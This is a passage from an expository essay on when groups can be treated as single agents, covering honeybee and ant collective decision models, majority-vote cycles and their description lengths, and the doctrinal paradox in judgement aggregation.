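Let *a* and *b* be the shares of scouts committed to sites A and B, and let *u* = 1 − *a* − *b* be the uncommitted share. For two sites, the model that Reina, Bose and colleagues (2018) use in *Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism* is

d*a*/dt = γ_A *u* − α_A *a* + ρ_A *ua* − β_B *ab*

d*b*/dt = γ_B *u* − α_B *b* + ρ_B *ub* − β_A *ab*

The four terms stand for scouts who discover the site on their own, scouts who abandon it, scouts recruited by dancers, and scouts sent back to the uncommitted pool by the other side's stop signals. The last two terms are products because recruitment and stop signalling each require two bees to meet. No term refers to a particular bee. The equations describe averages, and *Multi-agent decision-making dynamics inspired by honeybees* (2017) notes that their derivation assumes a very large population.

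They also explain what the stop signals are for. Pais, Hogan and colleagues (2013), in *A Mechanism for Value-Sensitive Decision-Making*, let discovery and recruitment increase with a site's value *v*, let abandonment fall as 1/*v*, and give stop signals a fixed rate σ. If the two sites are equally good, subtracting the second equation from the first gives

d(*a* − *b*)/dt = (*vu* − 1/*v*)(*a* − *b*).

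The stop signals have cancelled out, because each side loses the same number of scouts to them. They matter only through *u*. If the uncommitted share is above 1/*v*², the leading site recruits scouts faster than it loses them, and its lead grows. Otherwise any lead shrinks and the swarm is deadlocked. Stop signals keep the uncommitted pool full, and the rate needed to break the deadlock works out as

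σ* = 4*v*³/(*v*² − 1)².

The minimum stop-signal rate needed to choose between two equal sites is 3.6 if both have value 2 and 0.87 if both have value 5. A swarm with a rate of 1 therefore picks one of two good sites at random but keeps waiting if both are poor. Pais and colleagues argue that waiting is useful. In their simulation, a deadlocked swarm chooses a third, better site when scouts find one. If they find none, the swarm could still settle by gradually increasing its stop-signal rate.

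### From two populations to one noisy variable

The two equations still describe two groups of scouts. Marshall, Bogacz and colleagues (2009), in *On optimal decision-making in brains and social insect colonies*, reduced such descriptions further with a technique from neuroscience. It is easiest to follow in the brain model they started from, in which two groups of neurons collect evidence for two answers. Each group's activity *y* rises with its input *I*, decays at rate *k*, and suffers inhibition at rate *w* from the other group:

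d*y*_A/dt = *I*_A − *ky*_A − *wy*_B + noise

d*y*_B/dt = *I*_B − *ky*_B − *wy*_A + noise

Now replace the two activities with their sum *s* and their difference *x* = *y*_A − *y*_B:

d*s*/dt = (*I*_A + *I*_B) − (*k* + *w*)*s* + noise

d*x*/dt = (*I*_A − *I*_B) + (*w* − *k*)*x* + noise

If decay and inhibition are both strong, the sum quickly settles near a fixed value and we can forget about it. If they are also equal, the middle term in the second equation vanishes. What remains is one variable that drifts at a constant average speed towards the better answer while noise pushes it back and forth. This is the drift-diffusion model. The animal chooses A when *x* reaches a threshold *z* and B when it reaches −*z*. With drift *m* and noise of size *c*, the standard results are

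error rate = 1/(1 + e^(2*mz*/*c*²)), mean time = (*z*/*m*) tanh(*mz*/*c*²).

So three numbers are enough to predict how often the animal errs and how long it takes to decide. If it errs 12% of the time, doubling the threshold cuts the error rate to under 2% and makes decisions take about two and a half times as long. The procedure is optimal in that no other decides faster on average at the same error rate.

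For the bees, suppose that scouts convert supporters of the other site directly, at rates *r*_A and *r*_B, and that no scout is uncommitted or gives up. Then *b* = 1 − *a*, and

d*a*/dt = (*r*_A − *r*_B + noise) *ab*.

The factor *ab* scales the signal and the noise equally. It drops out if we measure the lead by *L* = ln(*a*/*b*), since

d*L*/dt = *r*_A − *r*_B + noise,

which is the drift-diffusion model again. A quorum of 80% corresponds to a threshold of ln 4, or about 1.4. (This last step uses the ordinary rules of calculus. Under the other common convention for random terms, a small correction remains, which is zero when the swarm is evenly split.)

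The result depends on how the members recruit. Adams and Atterbury (2019), in *Optimal Decision Making with Limited, Imperfect Information*, a set of lecture slides on the work of Marshall and colleagues, list the conditions:

| Model | Is the choice optimal? |
|---|---|
| Two groups of neurons | Yes, if decay and inhibition are equal and strong |
| Rock ants that switch sites directly | Only if each ant knows about all the sites |
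| Honeybees that don't switch directly | No |
| Honeybees that switch directly | Yes, once no uncommitted bees remain |

The last row doesn't describe real swarms very well. Seeley and colleagues observed scouts returning one another to the uncommitted pool, and showed that the direct-switching model always deadlocks between equal sites if scouts abandon their sites at even a tiny rate. For the stop-signal model, Pais and colleagues found only an approximate reduction. When the sites are good on average and differ little, the two shares quickly approach a curve and then move slowly along it, so their position on the curve serves as the single variable. This swarm trades speed against accuracy much as the drift-diffusion model does, but Pais and colleagues present evidence that it isn't optimal. The exact reduction therefore applies only to an idealised swarm, and predictions for a real one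 will have some error.

### Does a swarm obey the laws of perception?

If a swarm is like one animal, it might show the same regularities that psychologists find when individuals judge sounds, lights or weights. Reina and colleagues tested three of these by simulating their model with a finite number of bees, so that chance played a role. A decision required 80% of the bees to commit to one site. The key setting was the signalling ratio, the strength of dancing and stop signals relative to discovery and abandonment.

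Under Piéron's law, reaction time falls as a power of the stimulus's intensity *v*, so that time = *av*^(−*b*). Reina and colleagues gave 1,000 simulated bees two, three or four equally good sites with values from 5 to 15, and ran each case 100 times. The decision times fitted the law. The fit may be less impressive than it sounds because, as they point out, earlier work found that simple leaky integrators always produce Piéron's law if they gather evidence at a rate proportional to the stimulus.

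Under the Hick-Hyman law, reaction time grows in proportion to the information a choice requires. For *n* equally likely options, the information is normally log₂ *n* bits, so each doubling of the options adds the same amount of time. The simulated swarm chose among up to 15 sites, one of them usually better than the rest. Its decision time grew exponentially, so each additional site multiplied the time by a constant factor, which contradicts the law in its usual form. Reina and colleagues count this as agreement because they let the amount of information be an exponential function of *n*. But if we can choose the function after seeing the results, any increase in decision time will agree with the law.

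Under Weber's law, the smallest difference an animal can reliably detect is a constant fraction of the stimulus. Someone who can just tell 100 grams from 105 would need a difference of about 50 grams at one kilogram. Reina and colleagues considered a swarm choosing between two sites. They varied the value of one site from 7.5 to 12.5 and looked for the value of the other at which the swarm chose it 75% of the time. The detectable difference rose in proportion to the average value, consistent with Weber's law, although the range tested was less than a doubling. Signalling speeds up the choice, but it also makes the swarm less discriminating, since the fraction was larger when bees signalled more.

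These results come from simulated bees with one set of rates. In this model, unlike that of Pais and colleagues, scouts from better sites also give more stop signals. Reina and colleagues know of only one earlier test on a real colony, which used rock ants and did not find Weber's law. They suggest that evolution may have put less pressure on how rock ants decide, since a colony that splits between two similar nests can reunite later.

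### Colonies that choose better than their members

Some of the best experiments on real colonies compare a colony's choices with those of its members. Takao Sasaki and Stephen Pratt studied *Temnothorax rugatulus*, a small ant that readily moves nest and can choose a new one either alone or as a colony. In *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals* (2011), they offered a choice between two nests, one darker inside and the other with a smaller entrance, both features these ants like. They then added a decoy that was clearly worse than one of the two nests but not the other. A consistent chooser would ignore the decoy. Lone ants shifted towards the nest that was clearly better than the decoy, while colonies did not.

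In *Groups have a larger cognitive capacity than individuals* (2012), Sasaki and Pratt offered lone ants and whole colonies either two nests or eight, half of them good and half poor. Lone ants chose worse with eight nests than with two, while colonies' choices worsened much less. A lone ant has to inspect many nests herself, whereas an ant in a colony inspects only a few, and recruitment combines what the ants have found. According to *How collective comparisons emerge without individual comparisons of the options*, a simple rule reproduces the colonies' choices: each ant accepts or rejects a nest by a threshold, without comparing nests.

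In a further experiment, reported in *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals*, Sasaki, Pratt and Kacelnik (2018) tested how long the choice takes. If an animal compares its options directly, choosing between two should take longer than accepting one. If it processes them separately and chooses the first to reach a criterion, adding a second option should make the choice faster. The results fitted direct comparison for lone ants and separate processing for colonies. The simulated honeybee swarm took longer to choose as sites were added, so results from one species or model may not carry over to another.

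These experiments give a good reason to describe the colony as one agent. "It prefers dark nests with small entrances" predicts a colony's choices with fewer exceptions than a lone ant's, because the ant's choices also depend on which other nests she has seen. In 2013, however, Sasaki, Pratt and three colleagues reported that colonies were better than lone ants at telling nests apart only when the difference was small.

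### Fitting one agent to a group's behaviour

Most of these models start with the members and derive the group's behaviour. In *As One and Many*, Waade, Olesen and colleagues (2025) started from the group's behaviour instead. They simulated a group, recorded only what it observed and did, and fitted a model of a single agent to the record, much as a psychologist fits a model to a person's choices.

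The group played a game with three levers, which gave the preferred outcome with probabilities of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2. One member passed each outcome on to 4, 8, 16 or 100 decision-makers. The decision-makers already knew the probabilities and used active inference, the Bayesian theory that Friedman and colleagues applied to ants. Each voted for a lever, and a final member pulled one, choosing each lever with a probability equal to its share of the votes. Waade and colleagues estimated the group's action precision, a single number that measures how reliably an agent takes the action it considers best. They first checked that their method could recover a known precision, and it did so well for values up to 1.

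When all the decision-makers had the same precision, the group necessarily had that precision too, because pulling a lever with probability proportional to its votes is the same as copying one member at random. When the members' precisions differed, the group's estimated precision rose with their average, but less than proportionally. When the final member always followed the largest vote, the group became far more precise than its members, especially if it was large, because their random errors cancelled out. The estimates soon left the range in which the method works.

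In the last experiment, the members wanted different outcomes, and the group's estimated precision fell sharply. The fitted model allowed for only one preference, so it treated disagreement as noise. Someone who saw only this one number for all 100 members couldn't tell whether they were decisive but had conflicting goals, or were hesitant but all wanted the same thing. Only a group with conflicting goals would change its behaviour if half its members left.

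### What the lead leaves out

The single variable for a swarm also leaves out how many scouts are uncommitted. With 300 scouts, neither site has a lead if all are uncommitted or if 150 support each site, but the first swarm has barely started and the second may be deadlocked. In the drift-diffusion model, the two swarms are in the same state, and noise will sooner or later carry either one over a threshold. But in a stable deadlock, every small lead tends to shrink, so the swarm may stay deadlocked far longer than the model predicts, or forever. Distinguishing the two cases requires the uncommitted share as a second variable.

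A group can stop acting as one agent. Seeley and colleagues note that if a swarm takes off with its scouts evenly divided between two sites, it will have trouble staying together in flight. Rock ant colonies often split when two nests are similar. "The colony has moved to A" is then false for half the ants, and until they reunite, it is better to describe them as two agents.

We also can't use the lead to predict what a particular scout will do. In the close-up films, dances lasted 74 seconds on average with a standard deviation of 54, so we can't predict when the bee with the pink mark will stop, even if we know that site A is winning. To do that, we would have to follow her and count the stop signals she receives. But interfering with one scout matters less than blocking one ant's antennae did in the three-ant model. If one scout among several hundred can't give stop signals, the average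 rate and the prediction for the swarm hardly change.

### More scouts and more sites

Suppose each scout is uncommitted, committed to A, or committed to B. The table shows how many bits it takes to record the swarm's state at one moment, first scout by scout, then as the number of scouts committed to each site, and finally as A's lead over B.

| Scouts | Every scout | Two counts | One lead |
|---|---|---|---|
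| 30 | 48 bits | 9 bits | 6 bits |
| 300 | 475 bits | 15 bits | 9 bits |
| 3,000 | 4,755 bits | 22 bits | 13 bits |

Multiplying the number of scouts by ten multiplies the bits in the first column by ten, but adds only three or four bits to the last. The translation doesn't grow, because "the swarm favours A" means that more scouts are committed to A, regardless of how many scouts there are in total.

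If all scouts behave alike, a member-level description states their rules once and needs about eight rates for two sites. The drift-diffusion model needs three numbers. Both totals stay the same as the swarm grows, so the main advantages of the single-agent description are that it has a compact state and makes predictions with two short formulas instead of a simulation of hundreds of bees. The difference in the number of parameters grows if the members differ. *Contextuality in Collective Intelligence* describes research on rock ants in which each worker seemed to have her own threshold for accepting a nest. A member-level description then needs a threshold for every ant, while a single-agent description may still need only a few numbers.

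A larger swarm is also easier to predict. In the simulations by Reina and colleagues, the smallest difference in value that a swarm could reliably detect was about 2.9 with 10 bees, 0.7 with 100 and 0.17 with 1,000, according to the curve they fitted. With more bees, chance events average out, so the description of the swarm as taking the better site has fewer exceptions.

Adding sites makes the description longer. Reina, Marshall and colleagues (2016), in *Model of the best-of-N nest-site selection process in honeybees*, found that the dynamics change qualitatively when there are more than two sites. A single number for one site's lead over another can't describe a contest among ten sites, which takes at least nine numbers even if every scout has committed to a site.

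## A committee that ranks options by majority vote

A committee may need to rank its options so that it has a second choice if the first falls through. Suppose the members vote on the options two at a time, and the option that more members prefer wins each vote. An observer who describes the committee as one agent attributes a ranking to it and predicts that it will choose the higher-ranked option from any pair. In this description, "the committee prefers A to B" means that more than half of the members prefer A to B.

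There are *n*! = *n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1 ways to rank *n* options, so stating one ranking takes log₂(*n*!) bits. The verbatim record, which lists the winner of every pair, takes one bit per pair, or *n*(*n* − 1)/2 bits.

| Options | One ranking | List of all pairwise verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.6 bits | 3 bits |
| 10 | 22 bits | 45 bits |
| 100 | 525 bits | 4,950 bits |
| 1,000 | 8,529 bits | 499,500 bits |

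The ranking is shorter because some of a consistent agent's verdicts follow from others. If it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C, so the third verdict adds no information. If a committee's verdicts were always consistent, 525 bits would describe its preferences among 100 options, regardless of how many members it had.

### Majorities that go round in a circle

A committee's majority preferences aren't always consistent, even when every member's are. Three members are choosing a site for a library. The first ranks the sites park, station, school, the second ranks them station, school, park, and the third ranks them school, park, station. The park beats the station by two votes to one, the station beats the school by two to one, and the school beats the park by two to one. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785.

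Any ranking we ascribe to this committee contradicts at least one of its three majority votes. The site it chooses depends on the order of the votes. If it votes first between the park and the station, and then between the winner and the school, it chooses the school. Starting with a different pair leads to a different site.

In 2022, voters in Oakland, California, produced the same kind of cycle when they ranked three candidates for a school board seat. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, report that Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. The ranking Hutchinson, Resnick, Manigo comes closest to matching these results, because it contradicts only Manigo's win over Hutchinson, which had the smallest margin.

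### Every pattern is some electorate's majority

McGarvey (1953), in *A Theorem on the Construction of Voting Paradoxes*, proved that for any pattern of pairwise verdicts, majority voting in some electorate produces it. Such circles are therefore not the only oddity, and a slightly looser idea of an agent that allowed them would still not cover every committee.

The proof builds the electorate two voters at a time. Suppose there are four options and we want A to beat B. We add one voter who ranks them A, B, C, D and another who ranks them D, C, A, B. Both prefer A to B, but they disagree about the other five pairs, so their votes there cancel out. We then add two voters in the same way for each remaining pair, which makes every verdict the one we wanted, by a margin of two votes. This takes *n*(*n* − 1) voters, which is 12 for four options and 9,900 for 100.

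So knowing that a list of verdicts came from majority votes in a large electorate doesn't help shorten the list. As with Dennett's 900 dots, fewer than one in a thousand of the possible patterns of 4,950 verdicts has a description more than ten bits shorter than the full list.

*Social Indeterminacy* (Kalai, 2004) extends McGarvey's theorem from majority rule to a wide class of voting rules under which each voter has little power. *Incoherent majorities* (Nehring and Pivato, 2010) presents similar results for votes on logically connected propositions.

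### How many voters it takes

McGarvey's construction uses far more voters than necessary. We can find a lower limit by counting. If each of *m* voters can submit any of *n*! rankings, they can vote in at most (*n*!)^*m* ways, and each way produces one pattern. There are 2^(*n*(*n*−1)/2) patterns without ties. To produce all of them, the electorate needs

*m* ≥ (*n*(*n* − 1)/2) / log₂(*n*!),

which is the length of the verdict list divided by the length of one ranking. For large *n*, this is roughly *n*/(2 log₂ *n*). With 100 options it comes to 9.4, so nine voters are too few. Ten are too few as well, because an even number of voters can only produce a tie-free pattern with margins of at least two, and any one of them could then leave without changing it. The minimum is therefore at least 11.

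Richard Stearns made a counting argument of this kind in 1959, and also showed that *n* + 2 voters are always enough. Erdős and Moser (1964), in *On the Representation of Directed Graphs as Unions of Orderings*, lowered the upper limit to a constant times *n*/log *n*, so the two limits now differ only by a constant factor. Their construction also uses pairs of voters, but each pair settles more verdicts. Suppose two voters both rank ten options above ten others, and the second voter reverses the first one's order within each group of ten. They agree on 100 verdicts and cancel out on the rest. McGarvey's construction would need 200 voters for those 100 verdicts. Erdős and Moser proved that about *n*/log *n* such pairs, each handling many blocks of options at once, can produce any pattern.

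When there are few options, very small committees can produce almost any majority pattern. Bachmeier, Brandt and colleagues (2017), in *k-Majority Digraphs and the Hardness of Voting*, checked every tie-free pattern on up to ten options by computer. Three voters can produce every pattern on up to seven options and all but 96 of the 6,880 patterns on eight, counting patterns that differ only in the options' names as one. Five voters can produce every pattern on up to ten options.

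### What a small committee's verdicts reveal

The member-level description of a committee gives each member's ranking and the rule that the majority decides. For three members and 100 options, this takes about 1,574 bits, or about 525 per member. Describing the committee's verdicts can't take more bits than that, since the verdicts follow from the rankings, but it could take far fewer if most of the information in the rankings were lost in the vote.

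A construction in Salant's *On the learnability of majority rule* (2007) can be extended to show that majority votes may lose little information about the members' rankings. If the members are Ann, Ben and Cat, nine of the 100 options can serve as a ruler for Ann. She spaces them out through her ranking, while Ben puts all nine at the top of his and Cat puts them at the bottom of hers. When one of the nine is compared with an ordinary option, Ben's and Cat's votes cancel out and Ann's decides. The nine results show which of ten gaps in Ann's ranking the ordinary option falls into. If Ben and Cat each have a nine-option ruler too, the votes place each of the remaining 73 options in one of 10 × 10 × 10 positions. This gives about 728 bits of information, well above the 525 bits in a single agent's ranking. With more options and longer rulers, the ratio of this information to that in all three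 full rankings gets as close to 1 as we like.

The single ranking may still be the better description if it has few exceptions. Identifying one wrong verdict among 4,950 takes about 12 bits, so a single ranking with a list of exceptions is shorter than the three members' rankings if it gets no more than about 85 verdicts wrong.

Finding the best ranking is a separate problem. *Tournaments determined by three and five voters* (2026) describes it as removing every circle by reversing verdicts with the smallest possible total margin. In Oakland that meant reversing one verdict. Bachmeier and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard even with seven voters, so no known method solves every large case quickly. The committee may therefore have a short description that nobody can find.

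### Learning from past votes

An observer rarely knows the members' rankings and has to learn the committee's preferences from its decisions. Kalai (2003) asked how many examples an observer needs to learn the preferences of a single consistent chooser (*Learnability and rationality of choice*). The observer sees a random sample of choices and must, with high probability, predict most of the others correctly. Kalai proved that the number of examples needed grows only in proportion to the number of options *N*, and that no class of choice rules that treats the options alike is easier to learn.

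The required sample grows roughly in proportion to the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, which is the largest number of questions whose answers could come out in every possible combination. For a consistent agent choosing from pairs, the dimension is *N* − 1. It can't be larger because any *N* pairs drawn from *N* options include a loop, such as A–B, B–C and C–A, and a consistent agent can't choose A over B, B over C and C over A.

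The 2003 theorem covers individuals. For collectives, Kalai's 2001 working paper of the same title offered only a conjecture, that the choices of a large society which truly combines its members' preferences are never learnable from a modest sample. Salant then worked out the case of majority votes:

| Who chooses between pairs | Dimension for *N* options | For 100 options |
|---|---|---|
| One consistent agent | *N* − 1 | 99 |
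| Three-member committee | At least 3(*N* − 2), less than 99*N* | At least 294 |
| Very large electorate | *N*(*N* − 1)/2 | 4,950 |

For a committee of *r* members, the dimension is at least *Nr* − *r*². So when the options far outnumber the members, the data needed grow at least in proportion to the number of members.

The gap is wider if the observer wants to predict every verdict. For one agent, *N* − 1 well-chosen examples are enough, namely first over second, second over third, and so on. For a committee of three, the observer may need the full list of verdicts. In Salant's example, a committee chooses among options 1 to 5, and nine of its ten verdicts fit the ranking 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. The missing verdict is 1 against 5, which seems the easiest to predict. But if the members' rankings are 12345, 51234 and 23451, the committee gives the same nine verdicts and chooses 5 over 1.

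Describing the members as separate agents takes far fewer examples to learn than describing the committee as one agent. An observer who can watch the members individually needs at most 3(*N* − 1) examples. With 100 options, that is 297 choices by members, compared with as many as 4,950 by the committee.

### Would another voting rule help?

An aggregation rule turns the members' preferences or judgements into one preference or judgement for the group. Majority voting is one of many such rules, and Kenneth Arrow's theorem limits what a better one could do. Suppose there are at least three options, and the rule ranks each pair using only the members' rankings of that pair and follows the members when they are unanimous. If the rule produces a consistent group ranking whatever the members' own rankings are, it must copy the same member's ranking every time.

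A committee can avoid this by giving up the second condition. It might give each option points for its place in each member's ranking and add them up. This always yields a ranking, perhaps with ties, and takes about as many bits to describe as one agent's. But the committee's order of the park and the station can then change because one member moved the school in their ranking, so the committee's ranking may stop being valid when the list of options changes.

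### How often real majorities are inconsistent

All of this concerns what could happen. If real electorates almost never vote in circles, a ranking will usually describe them well. The most common test is whether an election has a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other one head to head. Todd and Volić looked for one in four collections of ranked ballots:

| Ballots | Elections | No Condorcet winner |
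|---|---|---|
| United States, mostly public offices | 538 | 2 |
| Scottish local councils | 1,070 | 14 |
| Australian states and mayors | 328 | 0 |
| Online polls | 22,309 | 5,884 |

The results from public elections are reassuring, but those from online polls are much less so. Some of the polls probably lacked a Condorcet winner because of ties, since many had only a few dozen ballots. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) separates ties from majority cycles in another collection. In that collection, 86% of elections had a Condorcet winner, another 8% had an option that tied with some rivals but lost to none, and 6% had neither. Among rankings of cities, however, 35% had neither.

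These figures understate how often majority voting fails to produce a complete ranking. *Outer Diversity of Condorcet Domains* (2026) points out that an election can have a Condorcet winner and still be inconsistent, because the losing options may beat each other in a circle. Bachmeier and colleagues tested whole majority patterns from a public library of preference data, which ranges from sushi to Formula 1 races, with between 4 and 44,000 voters. Of 354 patterns without ties, 294 (83%) were consistent, so a single ranking described them exactly. Three imaginary voters were enough to reproduce another 58, however many people had actually voted. One pattern, on 240 options, needed five imaginary voters, and the computation for the last pattern didn't finish.

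The objection is therefore strong, but it depends on voters having something in common. If three voters rank three options at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations, or 5.6%, give a circle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that with random rankings, the chance of avoiding every circle shrinks exponentially as options are added. Adding voters doesn't eliminate circles because, as Kalai notes in *Social Choice*, the probability of every pattern stays above some fixed level. *Social Choice and Threshold Phenomena*, a 2001 paper also by Kalai, proves that in a large society where no small group typically settles the outcome, knowing some of the society's choices need not allow any inference about the others. But Kalai found that the same societies typically choose consistently under different assumptions about how voters' preferences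 arise.

Large majorities can prevent circles. Each voter can agree with at most two of the three verdicts in a circle of three, so the three majorities can't all exceed two thirds. If no pair is tied, any longer circle contains a circle of three. An electorate of any size that settles every pair by more than two thirds therefore has a consistent ranking. For narrower majorities, Salant showed that the sample an observer needs depends on the number of options and the smallest margin, regardless of how many people vote.

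### Options along a line

In 1948 the economist Duncan Black described another way to avoid a circle. Suppose a club's committee has to set its annual fee. Its five members favour £10, £20, £30, £60 and £90, and each likes a fee less the further it moves above or below their favourite. Such preferences are called single-peaked. The median favourite, with as many members above it as below, is £30. It beats any higher fee because the members who favour £10, £20 and £30 all vote for it, and it beats any lower fee because those who favour £30, £60 and £90 do. By the same reasoning, one of any three fees on the list must beat the other two. With single-peaked preferences and an odd number of members, no circle can form.

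The committee's ranking is also single-peaked, so it can be described briefly. The lowest-ranked option must be either the lowest or the highest fee, the next-lowest must be at one end of the remaining fees, and so on. Each step takes one bit, so the whole ranking takes *n* − 1 bits. That is 9 bits for 10 options and 99 for 100, compared with 22 and 525 for an unrestricted ranking. This assumes that the observer already knows the order of the options along the line. For fees or dates, this requires no extra bits, but for 100 political candidates, describing the order could take another 524 bits.

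An observer can predict the winner from the median member's favourite alone, which takes 3.3 bits to specify among 10 options or 6.6 among 100. The median member's second choice may differ from the committee's, because people with the same favourite can disagree about what is next best. But if every member prefers whichever of two options is nearer their favourite, the median member's entire ranking is the committee's. A member's vote between £20 and £60 then depends only on which side of £40 their favourite lies, and the median member is always on the majority side. Moving a favourite along the line changes the ranking only at the midpoints between pairs of options, so 100 options allow at most 4,951 rankings. About 12 bits are therefore enough to specify the ranking if the observer knows where the options lie.

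A single line may not capture what the members care about. Bachmeier and colleagues placed 51 voters and a set of options at random in a two-dimensional space, and had each voter prefer the closer of any two options. With three options, all 30 simulated electorates had a consistent majority ranking. With 21 options, it took an average of 2.87 imaginary voters to reproduce the majority preferences. One voter is enough to reproduce a consistent ranking, so in most of these electorates some of the majority preferences went in a circle.

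### From three members to a thousand

The table below shows how the lengths in bits change as members join, for 100 options. The third column gives the upper limit on the number of bits the committee's verdicts can require.

| Members | All members' rankings | Any majority pattern, at most | Consistent majority | Single-peaked, known line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 525 | 525 | 525 | 99 |
| 3 | 1,574 | 1,574 | 525 | 99 |
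| 9 | 4,723 | 4,723 | 525 | 99 |
| 11 | 5,772 | 4,950 | 525 | 99 |
| 1,001 | 525,290 | 4,950 | 525 | 99 |

With up to nine members, describing the committee's verdicts can take nearly as many bits as describing all of its members' rankings. With ten or more, listing the verdicts takes fewer bits than listing the rankings, so adding members no longer raises the maximum description length. That maximum is more than nine times the length of one agent's ranking, and the list records the committee's decisions without identifying any preference that explains them.

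## A court whose verdicts must be consistent with one another

A committee that votes on pairs of options only has to say which one won. A court also has to give reasons, and the reasons have to support the verdict. Suppose three judges hear a claim for breach of contract. The defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it. The judges answer the three questions like this:

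| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge reasons correctly, but the majority view is that there was a contract, that the defendant breached it, and that the defendant isn't liable. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager used this example in 1993, and lawyers call the problem the doctrinal paradox. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) showed that any group voting on connected questions can run into it. This general problem is usually called the discursive dilemma.

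A majority can even accept each premise for a conclusion that every member of the group rejects. In another of List and Pettit's examples, the three employees who own a company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that the sacrifice is worth making only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and they can all bear the loss of pay. Each employee doubts a different condition, so every condition wins by two votes to one, although all three oppose giving up the pay rise.

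The questions can also come up months apart. A party may vote in January to cut taxes, in June to spend more on defence, and in September against cutting anything else. Even if every member's own budget adds up, a majority can back each of these decisions and leave the party with a budget that doesn't.

If we take the court to believe whatever most of its judges believe, as with the committee's preferences, the court is an agent that accepts two premises and denies what follows from them. Knowing that it accepts the premises doesn't help us predict its verdict.

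### Why a different voting rule may not help

List and Pettit asked whether another rule could do better than majority voting. They wanted the group's judgements to be complete (for every claim, the group accepts either the claim or its negation), consistent (it never accepts both) and deductively closed (it accepts whatever follows from the claims it accepts). They also set three conditions for the rule. Universal domain means the rule works for any combination of members' judgements, as long as each member's own judgements are complete, consistent and closed. Anonymity means the result doesn't depend on which member holds which set of judgements. Systematicity means the group's judgement on a claim depends only on who accepts it, and in the same way for every claim.

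They proved that no rule meets all these requirements when two or more people vote on two independent claims, on "both are true" and on "they aren't both true". Their proof relies on anonymity and systematicity, which together imply that whether a claim passes depends only on how many people support it. If one claim passes with three supporters out of five, every claim with three supporters must pass.

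If two judges join the contract case, one who accepts both premises and one who rejects both, then three of the five judges support each of the claims "there was a contract", "there was a breach" and "there wasn't both a contract and a breach". The court must therefore accept all three claims or none of them. Accepting all three is contradictory. So is accepting none, because completeness then requires the court to hold that there was no contract, that there was no breach, and that there were both. Adding more such pairs of judges extends the proof to any larger odd number. With an even number, some claim can have exactly as many supporters as its negation, so the court must accept both or neither.

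Like Arrow's theorem about rankings, this result applies to many rules besides majority voting, including unanimity and two-thirds rules. But List and Pettit acknowledge that systematicity is a demanding condition. A court could reasonably treat "the defendant is liable" differently from "there was a contract", because liability depends on whether there was a contract.

### What the court believes under each procedure

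Under a premise-based procedure, the judges vote on whether there was a contract and whether it was breached, and the court accepts the verdict that follows from those votes. It finds the defendant liable, although two of the three judges disagree. Under a conclusion-based procedure, the judges vote only on liability, and the defendant wins. The court then has no settled reason for its verdict, because rejecting either premise would justify it. Moen (2019), in *Redundant Group Agency*, notes that this leaves the group without beliefs we would expect an agent to have.

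A sequential procedure takes the questions in order and doesn't let a later answer contradict the earlier ones. For our three judges, the order makes a large difference:

| Order of questions | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract, breach, liability | yes | yes | yes |
| Liability, contract, breach | yes | no | no |
| Liability, breach, contract | no | yes | no |

Each order makes the court agree with a different judge on every question. An observer has to know the agenda as well as the votes to predict the court's beliefs. The same was true of the committee, whose choice of library site depended on which pair it voted on first.

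Pettit has defended a less mechanical procedure. The members vote, notice that the results conflict, discuss them, and change some of their votes until the results are consistent. An observer who knows only this procedure can predict that the contradiction will go away, but not which belief the group will give up.

The dilemma doesn't arise if the judges are alike enough. Suppose we can line them up so that, for each claim, all those who accept it stand on one side of all those who reject it. If there is an odd number of judges, the middle one is always in the majority, so the court's beliefs are the same as that judge's. A group can also give one member the authority to settle everything. In both cases, we can predict the whole group from a description of one member, so there is little reason to introduce a further agent.

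The court can also leave some questions open. List proved that if a group votes on *k* claims and accepts only those with more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the votes, the claims it accepts never conflict. Fewer than one member in *k* dissents from each accepted claim, so even if all the dissenters are different people, at least one member accepts every claim the group accepts. The contract case has three claims, so each needs more than two thirds of the votes. None gets that many, and the court would therefore have no view on the contract, the breach or the liability.

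### The argument for a separate agent

Under the premise-based procedure, the company accepts the pay sacrifice even though all three employees reject it. If they all rejected it because they thought the danger was trivial, the company would reject it too. The employees' judgements on the sacrifice itself are the same in both cases, so they don't determine the company's judgement, and "the company accepts it" isn't shorthand for how many employees do.

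In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, Pettit (2003) argues that every group that declares a purpose will face this dilemma. Such a group has to keep its collective judgements consistent, and Pettit concludes that this makes it an intentional subject.

The company still depends on its members, because their votes on the three premises, together with the procedure, fully determine what it accepts. List says in *Group agency and social ontology* that social scientists often need to ascribe intentional states to groups, but that group agency still has "individualistic" foundations. The dilemma only rules out translating the group's judgement on each claim into the members' judgements on that same claim. A slightly longer translation works for a company of any size and fits in one sentence: the company accepts a claim if it follows from premises that most members accept.

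In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit argue that not every collection of people is an agent. They deny that a bond market holds attitudes as an individual does, though newspapers may report that it expects inflation. They say that the dispositions and behaviour of individual investors already account for everything we need to explain. They also set three standards for an agent: it must try to have true beliefs, its attitudes must be consistent with one another, and it must be able to act on them. To meet the last standard, a group needs members who can act on its behalf, which a company has and a bond market lacks.

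Consistency alone doesn't make a group an agent. If the prices of two bonds imply different rates of inflation, traders can profit from the difference, and their trades tend to remove it. But the market has no goal of its own that it uses the resulting forecast to pursue. "The bond market expects 3% inflation" may still be a short and accurate summary of many trades. A group can therefore pass Dennett's test for a real pattern without being an agent by List and Pettit's standards.

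### Attitudes that everyone shares

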